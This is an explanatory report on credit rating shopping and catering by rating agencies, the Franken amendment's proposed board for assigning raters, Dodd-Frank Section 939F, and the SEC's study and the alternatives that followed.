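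This is better evidence of catering than the default comparison, because each agency had set its criteria before it saw the deal. The evidence is still incomplete because Moody's did not disclose its model's results. Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct them and could not check whether the reconstruction was accurate.

S&P also tended to give less AAA than its own model allowed when Moody's model was stricter. This is puzzling if S&P was catering to issuers, because an agency that caters should respond to a more lenient rival but has little reason to respond to a stricter one. The statistical tests do not firmly distinguish the two responses once all the controls are included. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers designed deals around Moody's model, and so sometimes asked S&P for less AAA than it would have granted. Consistent with this, the actual AAA shares differed from Moody's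 model by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.4 for S&P's.

### What happened as Fitch grew

Another approach is to see whether ratings get worse when issuers gain another rater to choose from. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch, which challenged Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds from the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 sample, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in the main transport category.

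Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher grades where Fitch had become stronger, and that these grades were less closely related to bond yields.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies with speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

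Ordinary shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. A company can add a Fitch rating but can't easily suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits an agency would lose by damaging its reputation. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the threat of losing those profits deters an agency from inflating a grade.

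Fitch could instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone. They also found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in industries where Fitch had a large market share, so companies there had not become harder to assess.

The claim that competition from Fitch inflated corporate ratings is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Neither this result nor the earlier finding of inflation transfers easily to structured products, where Fitch was already a substantial competitor.

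### Which agency the issuer hires

Some shopping seems to occur in corporate bonds. Kronlund looked for it in hiring decisions. He measured whether each agency had rated a company's existing bonds more or less favourably than its rivals had, then checked which agencies rated the company's new bonds.

The effect is clearest for bonds with a single rating. According to the *Internet Appendix for “Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?”*, the agency that had been most generous to a company was 11.5 percentage points more likely than the least generous to be the sole rater. The estimate adjusts for yearly changes in each agency's overall popularity. For bonds with two ratings, the gap was about 3 points and could be due to chance.

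An agency's generosity towards a particular company also tends to last. The agency that rated a company more favourably in a given year had also done so the year before in 76% to 81% of cases, depending on the agency. A company can therefore shop by looking at its old ratings, without asking for preliminary ones. A rule that forced issuers to disclose preliminary ratings would not reveal this kind of shopping.

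The timing of ratings is another clue. Kronlund found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale. S&P's grades were between 0.06 and 0.31 notches lower when they came after the sale, depending on the controls, even after he excluded ratings that S&P might have issued without being hired. The difference is small, but outsiders can observe late ratings, unlike most rejected ones.

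A company may choose an agency because it rates generously or because it understands the company better. In the second case, the agency's favourable ratings should prove accurate, but Kronlund found that bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default.

The number of ratings a bond had did not predict default within five years in a sample of about 59,000 bonds. An examiner who only compared bonds with one rating to bonds with several would have missed the shopping that Kronlund found. A company might buy one rating to save a fee, and such bonds would shrink any difference between the two groups.

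Becker and Milbourn note that several earlier studies found no evidence of shopping for corporate ratings. One sign of it in their own data is that Moody's and S&P gave slightly lower grades to bonds that Fitch had also rated. Companies may have turned to Fitch when the other two seemed harsh.

### Matching the pattern to the cause

Ratings can also fail when nobody has shopped or catered. The agencies may all have used a bad model, the economy may have done worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, or lenders may have started making worse loans. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied.

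| Explanation | One rating compared with several, for the same type and year | Published grade compared with the agency's model | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Singly rated securities do worse | The two match | Issuers hire the agencies that have been generous to them |
| Catering | Extra ratings give no protection, and may be a bad sign | The grade is too high where a rival is more lenient | Agencies later reverse their adjustments |
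| Shared model error | Little difference | The two match | All the agencies fail on the same kind of asset |
| Bad luck | Little difference | The two match | Other predictors of default fail too, and results even out over many years |
| Falling loan quality | Little difference | The two match, if the model uses accurate loan data | Losses rise with each new year of lending, whoever rated the security |

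Falling loan quality does not excuse the agency if the loan data already showed the decline, because the agency should then have demanded a larger cushion against losses. But even a careful agency could have been misled if lenders had falsified the data.

It is hard to rule out bad luck as the cause of downgrades in a single recession, because every security suffers from the same downturn. Benmelech and Dlugosz use corporate bonds as a benchmark. In the recession of 2001–2002, Moody's downgraded 30% of them by an average of 1.8 notches, compared with an average of 5.6 notches for the structured products it downgraded in 2008. Some of that gap is expected because tranches are more sensitive to a downturn than ordinary bonds, but agencies are supposed to allow for that sensitivity when they rate tranches.

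Shared model error is the strongest rival to rating shopping as an explanation for the mortgage crisis. On average, 70% of the assets in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied were residential mortgage or home equity securities, and the agencies' models underestimated how many of these could fail together. The three agencies' ratings of the underlying tranches had correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. Agreement that close could come from a shared mistake or from agencies matching one another, and we can't tell which from default records alone.

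More than one explanation can also apply to the same rating. S&P's assumption about corporate defaults was a modelling error, but the error was particular to S&P, so issuers could choose S&P to benefit from it. To separate error from catering, an examiner needs the model's output from the time of the rating and the agency's reasons for departing from it. Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their main assumptions, their fees and every discretionary adjustment so that outsiders can make this comparison.

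## How a clearinghouse would assign raters: the Franken amendment

If agencies published their models and adjustments, outsiders could detect shopping and catering more easily, but the issuer would still choose who rates its debt. In May 2010 the US Senate voted to end that choice for structured finance products. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota, a new Credit Rating Agency Board would have assigned an agency to each deal. Before the bill became law, Congress changed it to require a study before the mandate, and the board was never created. Its design is still relevant because anyone who wants a third party to assign raters faces the same choices.

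### Where the idea came from

*The Rating Agencies*, a 2008 chapter by the New York University economists Richardson and White, proposed that the SEC house a "centralized clearing platform". An issuer would apply to the platform, which would choose the agency, and the issuer would still pay. *Ratings Reform* (2010), a Macroresilience blog post that opposes the plan, quotes the three advantages Richardson and White claimed for it. Investors could not free-ride, because the issuer would pay; the conflict of interest would disappear, because a regulator would pick the agency; and agencies would compete on quality, because the regulator could favour those that did excellent work. Congress can order the first two by statute, but the third requires a way to measure quality.

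Richardson and White also proposed an opposite remedy, withdrawing the regulations that gave ratings their legal force. The Senate took up both ideas. According to HousingWire's *dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals*, it passed Franken's amendment and, by 61 votes to 38, one by Senator George LeMieux of Florida that aimed to remove the agencies from federal law.

In the floor debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), Senator Charles Schumer compared Franken's scheme to the "wheel" that assigns judges at random in a New York federal court so that litigants can't pick a friendly one. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, liked the aim but opposed the amendment. He said that agencies are not all equal and that an arbitrary choice might fall on one that couldn't do the job. The amendment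 passed 64 to 35, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146* shows 11 Republicans voting for it.

### Who sits on the board

The amendment would have become Section 15E(w) of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, published in May 2011, reprints it in full. The amendment would have given the SEC 180 days to create the board as a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes rules under the SEC's supervision. The SEC would have appointed the first members for four years and then arranged elections.

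The board had to have an odd number of members, with a majority from the investor industry and at least one member each from the issuers, the rating agencies and outside the industry. If each member counts in only one group, the board needs at least seven seats, four of them for investors.

Franken argued that institutional investors have a stake in accurate ratings because they rely on them when they invest, according to *SRO Envisioned by Senate Bill's Franken Amendment Could Revolutionize Assignment* (2010), on Jim Hamilton's blog. This is true of a pension fund that would lose money on an overrated bond, but less true of an insurer whose capital requirement falls when the grade rises, so the board's designer has to decide which investors get seats. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, a law review article that favours the board on balance, warns that some groups of investors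 would have no seat. Rotating the seats would help, but might make the board less efficient.

The board could charge the agencies to cover its costs. Members and staff could not accept loans or gifts of more than nominal value from agencies, issuers or investors. Anyone discussing a job with one of them had to disclose the talks and withdraw from matters involving that prospective employer. But the amendment set no cooling-off period, so a member could send work to an agency for four years and join it a month later.

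### Which agencies qualify

An agency would apply to the board separately for each category of structured product, with evidence that it can rate those products. The SEC would define the categories. If they are narrow, the agencies in each will know the product, but there may be only one or two of them, which would make a lottery pointless. If they are broad, a complicated CDO may go to an agency that has only rated car loans.

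In 2011 only eight agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities, and the largest three accounted for about 94% of outstanding ratings on structured products. Dyess suggests creating a fund, modelled on the one that insures US bank deposits, to pay for smaller agencies to gain experience.

Arrangers might also avoid the scheme. The SEC asked whether they could design securities that fell just outside the definition of a structured finance product and so keep choosing their own raters.

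### How an issuer asks for a rating

The central rule bars issuers from asking an agency for an initial rating and requires them to apply to the board instead. This stops an arranger from collecting several opinions and hiring the most generous agency, as long as the board assigns an agency to each deal only once.

A second post by Macroresilience describes how an arranger could keep cancelling the deal, changing the loan pool slightly and reapplying until it draws a lenient agency. If one agency in three is lenient and every draw is independent, the arranger has a 33% chance of drawing a lenient one on the first application, a 1 − (2/3)³ or about 70% chance within three applications, and an 87% chance within five.

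Section 15E(w) has no rule on withdrawn applications, so the board would have had to write one. It could have sent any similar deal from the same arranger back to the original agency for, say, six months. It would then have needed a test of similarity, such as the share of loans the two pools have in common.

The text also leaves a gap by banning requests for an initial rating without mentioning indicative ratings, which are private previews. An arranger that could still collect previews would know in advance which agencies were likely to rate its deal favorably, and could withdraw the deal if it was assigned a different agency. A designer would have to ban previews or allow them only from the assigned agency.

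### Lottery, rotation or past performance

The Senate let the board choose the method for selecting agencies. The board had to evaluate several methods, including a lottery and a rotation, and publish its choice. It also had to consider each agency's capacity and past evaluations, feedback from institutional investors, and a way to give more work to agencies that had performed well. The method could not take the issuer's preferred agency into account.

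A rotation spreads the work evenly, but an arranger that knows the order can time its application to get the agency it wants. A lottery prevents this, but Dodd's objection applies if every agency has an equal chance. With 300 deals a year and three agencies that can handle 180, 90 and 30, an equal lottery would send about 100 deals to each and overload the two smaller agencies. Weighting the draw by capacity solves that problem, but it guarantees the largest agency 60% of the business however well it performs, and every agency gains by overstating its capacity. The SEC raised the possibility that an agency would accept more work than it could handle, or work it didn't understand, to increase its revenue.

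Weighting the draw by past performance would reward accuracy, but only if the board can measure it.

The ban on considering the issuer's preference has a drawback, since an arranger may know which agency best understands an unusual type of loan. It may also know which agencies its buyers will accept, though the board could ask investors directly.

### When an agency refuses

An agency could turn down an assignment if it gave the board a written explanation, and the board would then select another agency. Once a year, the board would send the explanations to the SEC, which would publish them in its inspection reports.

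The amendment would have revealed refusals like Eric Kolchinsky's at Moody's, but possibly months after investors had bought the securities. Disclosing them before the sale would be more useful.

If agencies could refuse any number of assignments, they could protect their records by avoiding difficult deals. If the careful agencies refuse the weakest deals, the careless ones end up rating them. But if no agency may refuse, some will have to rate products they don't understand. A board could allow each agency a fixed number of refusals a year and count any beyond that against it when assigning work.

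### What the fee rewards

An assigned agency could charge only a "reasonable" fee, but the text is inconsistent about who decides what is reasonable. One clause gives the decision to the SEC, another requires the board to define the term, and a third lets agencies set their own fees unless the board sees a need for rules. A designer has to settle this, because an agency with guaranteed work has little reason to keep its price down. If the fee is too low, agencies may skimp on the analysis or not apply. The SEC asked whether the fees for ratings outside the scheme could serve as a benchmark.

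The timing of an agency's fee may matter more than its size. Macroresilience argues that the real flaw in structured finance is that agencies are paid only if the deal goes ahead, and without a AAA rating it often won't. Under that arrangement, even a monopoly agency paid by the regulator would loosen its standards to bring more deals to market.

The objection is strong, but paying agencies when they deliver a rating would answer much of it. Suppose an agency receives 100 assignments at $500,000 each, and 60 of the deals go ahead if it is strict and 90 if it is lenient. If it is paid only for deals that go ahead, leniency raises its income from $30 million to $45 million. If it is paid for each rating it delivers, it makes $50 million either way. Leniency might still attract more deals the following year, but an agency with a fifth of the assignments would get only a fifth of the extra work,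 while a monopoly would get all of it. The Senate text does not specify when the fee is due.

The SEC also asked about paying half the fee at the start and the rest over the life of the security, with payments stopping if it defaults. For AAA ratings, this would be a weak incentive. If the deferred half is $250,000 and 0.3% of the agency's AAA-rated securities default, the expected penalty is at most $750 a deal.

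Somebody also has to pay for monitoring the rating after the sale. If the agency negotiates that fee with the arranger, it again has an incentive to please the arranger.

### Further ratings and the disclaimer

Once it had the assigned rating, an issuer could buy as many others as it liked. Its public statements would have to make clear which rating came from the assigned agency. Investors would therefore know that every rated deal had one assigned rating, and they could assume it was low if an issuer left it out. Sen. Roger Wicker's office promised in *Franken, Wicker, Schumer, Nelson Take On Conflicts of Interest* (2010) that all ratings, and any discrepancies between them, would be public. But Section 15E(w) contains no express duty to publish the assigned rating, and a designer should add one.

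Letting issuers buy ratings in addition to the assigned one would bring back some of the bias from shopping. Suppose an issuer gets two more opinions and publishes the higher one. If the agencies' errors are independent with standard deviation s, that added rating is 0.56s too high on average, and the average of the two published ratings is 0.28s too high. An investor who wants an unbiased grade would have to use only the assigned rating.

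An assigned agency's grade might still be biased. The SEC asked whether the agency would grade generously in the hope of winning the arranger's other business. The scheme could bar the agency from selling further ratings to that arranger for a year or two, though some agencies might then decline to join.

The amendment also required each assigned rating to carry a disclaimer that the federal government had not evaluated, approved or certified it. Standard & Poor's objected that investors might still think the government endorsed the ratings and rely on them too heavily, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. The think tank Demos, which supported the amendment, replied that a wide gap between the assigned rating and one the issuer had bought could prompt investors to do more of their own research. Although the government would not have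 evaluated the rating itself, a federally supervised board would have vetted the agency that issued it.

### Scoring raters when almost nothing defaults

The board would have to evaluate every agency at least once a year, considering how the securities it rated had performed, how its accuracy compared with its competitors', and how effective its methods were. This evaluation is the hardest part of the scheme, because AAA securities should almost never default, so the board would have few defaults with which to judge the ratings.

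In an invented example, two agencies each give a AAA to 300 independent deals. Each of the strict agency's AAAs has a 0.1% chance of defaulting within five years, compared with 0.3% for the lenient agency's. If the chance of default is p, the chance of no defaults is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 74% for the strict agency and 41% for the lenient one. The board would therefore learn little from a clean record. If it starts out thinking that an agency is equally likely to be strict or lenient, a clean record raises the chance that the agency is strict from 50% to only 65%.

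Ranking the agencies by their defaults would also work badly. The strict agency would have fewer defaults than the lenient one only 49% of the time. They would tie 39% of the time, and the lenient agency would have fewer 12% of the time.

If each agency rated 3,000 deals, the strict one would come out ahead about 95% of the time. But arrangers sold only 26 US conduit mortgage securities in 2023. At that rate, an agency that rated all of them would need more than a century to reach 3,000.

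Defaults also cluster in recessions, so real deals are not independent. If the outcomes of any two deals have a correlation of just 0.01, then 300 deals provide only as much information about the default rate as 300/(1 + 299 × 0.01), or about 75, independent deals. In an extreme case, 93% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 with a AAA rating later fell to junk, according to Wicker's office. A board would have seen years of clean records, then mass downgrades at all the large agencies at once.

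Five-year default rates also take so long to measure that the agency may have replaced its models and analysts by then. The SEC asked whether the length of the evaluation period would distort ratings. Agencies might rate too high if the period were short, because problems would appear after the evaluation, and too low if it were long, to reduce the risk of a later downgrade.

### Measures that reveal more than AAA defaults

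A lottery makes all of these measures fairer. In the studies of mortgage securities and CDOs, comparing agencies was difficult because issuers had chosen their own raters, so each agency may have rated different kinds of deal. If the board picks agencies at random, agencies in the same category receive comparable deals, apart from any they refuse.

Securities with lower ratings default more often, so there are more defaults to compare. If 2% of the strict agency's BBB securities default and 4% of the lenient agency's do, a comparison of 300 deals from each would rank the strict agency ahead about 90% of the time. But an agency may be strict about BBB and lenient about AAA, and before 2008 agencies seem to have faced different pressures on the two grades.

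Another option is to check whether higher grades default less often than lower ones. The Progressive Policy Institute, which defends letting issuers pay for ratings, points out that ratings passed this test over ten years even for the mortgage securities and CDOs of the crisis. But the test is too easy because it ignores how high the default rates are. An agency would pass if 10% of its AAAs, 20% of its AAs and 40% of its BBBs defaulted, even though a 10% default rate would be disastrous for AAAs. An agency that raised every grade by two notches would score as well as before.

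Demos proposed counting the investment-grade bonds that default or lose significant value, and comparing long-term yields on securities with the same rating. Losses of value are more common than defaults. But market prices also depend on how easily a security trades, and investors themselves misjudged CDOs before the crisis. Downgrades are also more common than defaults, but an agency can keep its count low by delaying them.

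A better measure could build on LeMieux's amendment, which called for the SEC to study tying each grade to a range of default probabilities and expected losses under standard conditions of stress. A board could also have agencies forecast the losses on each loan pool. Every pool would then provide a result, even if no tranche defaulted. Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points and the lenient agency underestimates losses by half a point on average. With 300 independent deals each, the standard error of the difference between the two agencies is 2 × √(2/300), or 0.16 points, so the half-point gap would be clearly detectable. A serious weakness of this measure is that an agency can forecast average losses well and still underestimate how many loans will fail together, which is the error that ruined AAA ratings in 2008.

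A board could also assign a sample of deals to two agencies without telling either about the other. If the difference between their grades has a standard deviation of one notch, the board could detect an average gap of half a notch from 50 such deals, without waiting for any defaults. The comparison would identify the more generous agency but not the more accurate one. If the board rewarded agreement, agencies would learn to give the grade they expected from their rivals.

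The remaining option is to review the agencies' methods, which the Senate text also required. The board could check whether an agency had followed its own model and justified its adjustments. If the board also judged the model itself, agencies might adopt whatever approach it favoured. Standard & Poor's warned that the scheme would make rating opinions more alike. If all the agencies made the same error, comparing them would not reveal it.

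Pool forecasts and double assignments are the most promising of these measures for ranking the agencies, because both produce enough data within a few years. AAA defaults are better for exposing gross failure than for deciding which agency gets a slightly larger share of next year's deals.

### What Section 939F requires

The House bill had no equivalent provision. In June 2010, as negotiators from the two chambers merged the bills, House Democrats proposed replacing Franken's scheme with a study, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers put off overhaul of risk rating agencies for Wall Street firms*. The negotiators agreed to the study, then strengthened the deal. American Banker's *House, Senate Agree to Rating Firms Regulatory Body After Study* reported that the SEC would have to set up the clearinghouse after the study unless it found a more appropriate mechanism. Dodd said he had worried about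 mandating a clearinghouse before anyone had analysed whether it was feasible. Dyess attributes the retreat to an outcry from the rating industry. Franken accepted the compromise and said it meant "definite action will be taken".

The result was Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which appears in the US Code as *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020). It gave the SEC 24 months from 21 July 2010 to study assigned ratings and report to Congress. The SEC must then establish by rule a system that assigns agencies to make the initial ratings of structured finance products. The system must prevent the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from selecting the agency that makes and monitors those ratings. The SEC must give "thorough consideration" to the Senate's scheme, and must adopt it unless it finds that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors.

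The SEC submitted its report on 18 December 2012, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. The report was about five months late, but submitting it triggered the SEC's duty to make a rule. Section 939F sets no deadline for the rule and no date on which the duty expires.

The SEC's duty is to make the rule as it "determines is necessary or appropriate" to serve the public interest or protect investors. This could mean that the SEC may decide no rule is necessary, or only that it may decide what the rule contains. The second, stricter reading fits the wording better, since Congress would hardly have needed a separate exception for a better alternative if the SEC could decline to act. But Franken described the provision in looser terms in a July 2013 speech, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), saying it gave the SEC "the authority to issue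 rules".

The requirement to stop issuers from selecting the agency is part of the basic duty, so it appears to apply to any alternative adopted under the exception. On that reading, the SEC may replace the board and its lottery with another method of assignment, but not with a system that lets the issuer choose.

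## What the SEC found, and what was done instead

The SEC staff's report of December 2012 compared three courses of action and recommended that the SEC hold a roundtable to discuss them, but did not decide whether a third party should assign raters. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 and, as far as the public record shows, had not proposed an assignment rule by late 2026. Meanwhile, US and European regulators have relied on milder rules that let issuers keep choosing their agencies.

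### The 2012 study

Section 939F required the SEC to study the conflicts of interest that arise when issuers or subscribers pay for ratings, the feasibility of an assignment system, ways to measure the accuracy of ratings, and other payment methods that might reward accuracy. On feasibility, the SEC had to consider how to set and pay fees, whether investors would come to rely on the government's involvement, and whether the system raised constitutional problems.

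The SEC allowed 120 days for comments. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the staff reviewed 32 letters, six from rating agencies and the rest from others, including investors, trade associations and academics. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also read the letters. It reported in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) that a number of them favoured the Senate's scheme, but slightly more opposed all the alternatives to the current system. Opponents feared new conflicts of interest and the cost of switching. So few letters are weak evidence of wider opinion.

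Both sides also lobbied in person. The SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* lists a meeting with Standard & Poor's in May 2012 and one with Senator Franken on 12 July. Franken returned with Senator Schumer on 25 July, four days after the report was due.

The SEC asked commenters to judge each proposal by seven criteria that GAO developed in 2010. The last column of the table applies them to the Senate's scheme.

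| Criterion | Question | The Senate's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does it reduce the conflict between the agency and whoever pays? | The issuer pays but cannot choose the assigned agency |
| Accountability | Do agencies answer for accurate and timely ratings? | Only if the board can measure accuracy |
| Competition | Do agencies compete on quality and price? | Good work can earn more assignments, but guaranteed work weakens price competition |
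| Transparency | Can the market see how agencies get work and fees? | The board publishes its selection method, but need only give its evaluations to Congress |
| Feasibility | How easily can it start? | It needs a new body, staff and rules |
| Market acceptance and choice | Will the market accept the ratings? | Investors may still insist on particular agencies |
| Oversight | Who checks that it works? | The SEC supervises the board and reports to Congress on its future within five years |

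The criteria have no weights, and they can conflict. For example, strictly limiting the issuer's choice improves independence but may reduce market acceptance.

According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC staff compared three options: establishing an assignment system, modifying the existing Rule 17g-5 programme for unsolicited ratings, or changing how agencies earn their money. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings for Structured Products* notes that the staff's report made no definitive recommendations about them.

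### Three doubts about assignment

The staff's first concern was that issuers could still shop for the additional ratings that the scheme allowed. Investors who read ratings critically could compare these with the assigned rating, which would remain visible. But where a regulation or an investment guideline accepts a rating from any registered agency, an inflated additional rating might satisfy the rule. Regulators could prevent this in their own rules by referring only to the assigned rating.

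The staff also worried that some agencies would not join, since the Senate's text let agencies apply but did not require them to. An agency outside the scheme could still sell additional ratings once the board had made its assignment. Suppose there are 100 deals a year, and a large agency can expect issuers to hire it as an additional rater on 80% of them, at $500,000 each. It earns $40 million by staying out. If it joins and the board assigns it 30 deals, it can also sell additional ratings on 80% of the other 70, for a total of $43 million. Joining therefore adds only $3 million, before the cost of the board's fees and evaluations. If the board also restricts an assigned agency's other business with the same arranger, the agency may earn more by staying out.

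Congress could make participation a condition of registration, but an agency can give up its registration. Parsont warns in *NRSRO Nullification* that Moody's, S&P and Fitch might do so to escape the stricter parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, which apply only to registered agencies. The act also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, which made registration less valuable and the threat to leave more credible. State insurance rules still give agencies a strong reason to stay registered.

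The third doubt was that the market might not change even if most agencies took part. A board that assigned work by capacity would send most of it to the three largest agencies. Arrangers might also keep hiring the agencies named in investors' guidelines and treat the assigned rating as an extra cost.

Supporters can reply convincingly that the scheme is meant to stop agencies from winning deals by grading generously, and that it could do so even if every agency kept its market share. But the benefit would be limited to the assigned rating. If investors paid more attention to the ratings the arranger had bought, agencies would still have a reason to inflate those.

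In its request for comment, the SEC had also raised the concern that arrangers might not want to wait for an agency to be assigned. If the first agency refused, or found halfway through that it lacked the expertise, the sale could be delayed by weeks. Lenders might then extend less credit or finance their loans without selling securities. The SEC also asked whether more trustworthy ratings might instead bring investors back, but only a trial could have shown which effect was larger.

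Most of these objections concern gaps in the Senate's version, which the SEC could have tried to fill in its own rule, but it wasn't clear how far its powers went. Some commenters questioned whether the SEC could set up certain models by rule, and the models' designers disagreed about whether setting them up required new legislation.

### Other ways to pay for ratings

GAO had identified five alternative models by 2010 and seven by January 2012. One was random selection, which resembles the Senate's scheme. The SEC asked for comments on four others.

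Under the **investor-owned model**, large, sophisticated investors would set up and run their own rating agency. An issuer would need one rating from that agency and a second from an agency of its choice. Grundfest and Petrova propose a version of this in *Buyer Owned and Controlled Rating Agencies*. Like assignment, the model would give investors at least one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked. But the investors would first have to agree on how to share the cost, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The SEC asked whether it should compel them to take part.

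The **stand-alone model** would pay the agency from a charge on the first sale of a security and on every later trade, split between the issuer or seller and the buyer. The agency would earn money over the life of the security, but the amount after the first sale would depend on how much the security traded. With a charge of 0.01%, the first sale of a $500 million security would bring in $50,000. If a tenth of it changed hands each year for five years, the later trades would add only $25,000. The agency would earn nothing if the first sale fell through, so it would still have an incentive to approve deals, as it does under today's contingent fees.

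In the **designation model**, any registered agency could rate a new security. The issuer would give all of them the data and pay the fee to an administrator. The investors who bought the security would decide which agencies received the money, with each investor's say proportional to their holdings. Investors would divide a maintenance fee in the same way every quarter.

Suppose the fee is $400,000 and three agencies, A, B and C, rate the deal. An investor with 60% of the security directs its whole share of the fee to A, and an investor with the other 40% splits its share equally between A and B. A receives $320,000, B receives $80,000 and C receives nothing. This rewards research that investors find useful, but only investors who buy the security can direct the fee. An investor who stayed away because of C's low rating has no share to give C, although C may have saved that investor more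 money than A or B did.

The hedge fund manager Pershing Square suggested a variation in which agencies would wait some time after the sale before publishing a rating. The arranger could no longer use the rating to sell the security, which would remove much of the reason to shop. But investors who may buy only rated securities could not take part in the sale unless their rules changed.

The **user-pay model** would require everyone who uses a rating to contract with the agency and pay for it. Users would include anyone with a rated security or loan on an audited balance sheet, anyone with a long or short position in such debt, and anyone whose contracts refer to a rating. Auditors would check that they had paid. This tackles the free-riding that helped end the original investor-paid system, but it would require tracing and billing a very large number of users.

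In all four models, some of the people who own, pay or reward the agency would hold the securities it rates, so they may not always want accurate ratings.

Nobody had tried any of the seven models by 2012. Some of their designers told GAO that the SEC had not contacted them, and that they had little reason to develop the details because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to take up the models. GAO recommended that the SEC consult the designers, and the SEC later did.

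### The roundtable and the missing rule

According to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013), three panels met in Washington on 14 May 2013 to discuss assignment, unsolicited ratings and alternatives to the issuer-pays model. The advocacy group Better Markets sent its securities specialist, Steve Hall, to argue that the SEC should set up an independent assignment system "without delay". The group cited its estimate that the financial crisis would cost the US more than $12.8 trillion. That figure shows how much is at stake if ratings help to cause another crisis, but it is the cost of the whole crisis, not the part that assignment would have prevented.

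In its *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda*, the SEC asked whether scoring agencies by their performance would interfere with the substance of their ratings, which US law forbids it to regulate. Yet under the Senate's scheme, a board supervised by the SEC would have judged how effective each agency's methods were and used the results when assigning work. Scores based only on outcomes, such as errors in forecasting losses, would be easier to defend under this law than judgements about an agency's model. The SEC also asked whether participation should be voluntary and what would happen if eligible agencies stayed out.

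The roundtable did not lead to an assignment rule. The US Code still requires the SEC to make one, according to a version of *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* updated during the Congress that began in January 2025. The law sets no deadline, so supporters cannot point to a date on which the SEC broke it, although the SEC's inaction is hard to reconcile with the word "shall".

The SEC did adopt many other rules for rating agencies in 2014. They covered agencies' governance and disclosures, as well as the outside firms that check the loans behind a security, as Clayton did for the Citigroup deal described earlier. Those firms must certify their work, and issuers and underwriters must make the findings public. Better loan data helps honest agencies and makes it harder for careless ones to plead ignorance, but the arranger still decides which agency to hire.

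### Opening the data to agencies that were not hired

The main American alternative to assignment was already in place by then. In 2009 the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 so that agencies the arranger had not hired could see the same data as the agency it had hired. The SEC hoped the threat of an independent rating would make it harder for arrangers to pressure the agencies they paid.

The rule works through two sets of password-protected websites. When a hired agency starts work on a structured product, it adds the deal to a list on its own site, with the type of security, the issuer's name, the starting date and the address of the arranger's site. The arranger promises in writing that it will post everything it gives the hired agency on the arranger's site at the same time. Any other registered agency can use both sites once it certifies that it wants the data only to produce or monitor ratings.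 If one of these agencies looks at ten or more deals in a year, it must also rate at least a tenth of them.

This solves a problem, because the loan data behind a structured product is often private and an outsider could not rate the product without it. But agencies publish few unsolicited ratings, because the work is unpaid and a harsh rating may annoy an arranger whose business they want. An investor could pay for the rating instead, but other investors would benefit without paying.

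Timing may be another obstacle. An uninvited agency can start only when the hired one does, and it has no working relationship with the arranger. In 2011 the SEC asked whether uninvited agencies had enough time to finish before the sale, and whether a compulsory waiting period would help. It also asked whether arrangers were imposing terms on uninvited agencies that they did not impose on hired ones.

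Unsolicited ratings are so rare that the threat of exposure is weak. Suppose a much lower rating from an uninvited agency would cost the hired agency $2 million in future business. If uninvited agencies rate one deal in 50, the expected cost of inflating a rating is at most $40,000, compared with a fee of perhaps $500,000. They would have to rate one deal in four for the expected cost to match the fee. They would probably rate that many only if somebody paid them, for example from a small charge on every deal.

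The SEC described the programme as similar in purpose to Section 939F, because it stops the arranger from making one agency the only one able to rate a deal. But the arranger still chooses the agency it pays. If Section 939F requires the SEC to end that choice, as its wording suggests, even a much improved Rule 17g-5 would not meet that requirement.

The SEC's other conflict rules also let issuers choose their raters. They require agencies to disclose and manage most conflicts and ban a few, such as rating for a client that supplied a tenth or more of the agency's revenue.

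### Paying for the work and disclosing the visit

In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with S&P, Moody's and Fitch on home mortgage securities. The agencies would charge for each stage of their work, whether or not the arranger hired them for the final rating. They would also disclose which deals arrangers had submitted to them for an initial review, so that investors could see when an arranger had approached an agency and then gone elsewhere.

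Upfront fees make shopping more expensive, but they don't necessarily stop it. In the earlier example, a preliminary rating cost $50,000 and each extra notch was worth $200,000 to the issuer. Suppose the agencies' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one notch, and the issuer decides in advance how many agencies to consult. A third agency raises the expected best grade by 0.28 notches, or about $56,000, and a fourth raises it by 0.18 notches, or about $37,000. An issuer that must pay $50,000 for each rating will stop at three.

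A large upfront fee reduces the expected bias from 1.54 notches to 0.85. If the issuer pays only $5,000 for a rating it doesn't publish, the fee is too small to have this effect, because consulting even a tenth agency adds about $11,000. Agencies competing for work have a reason to keep the upfront fee low.

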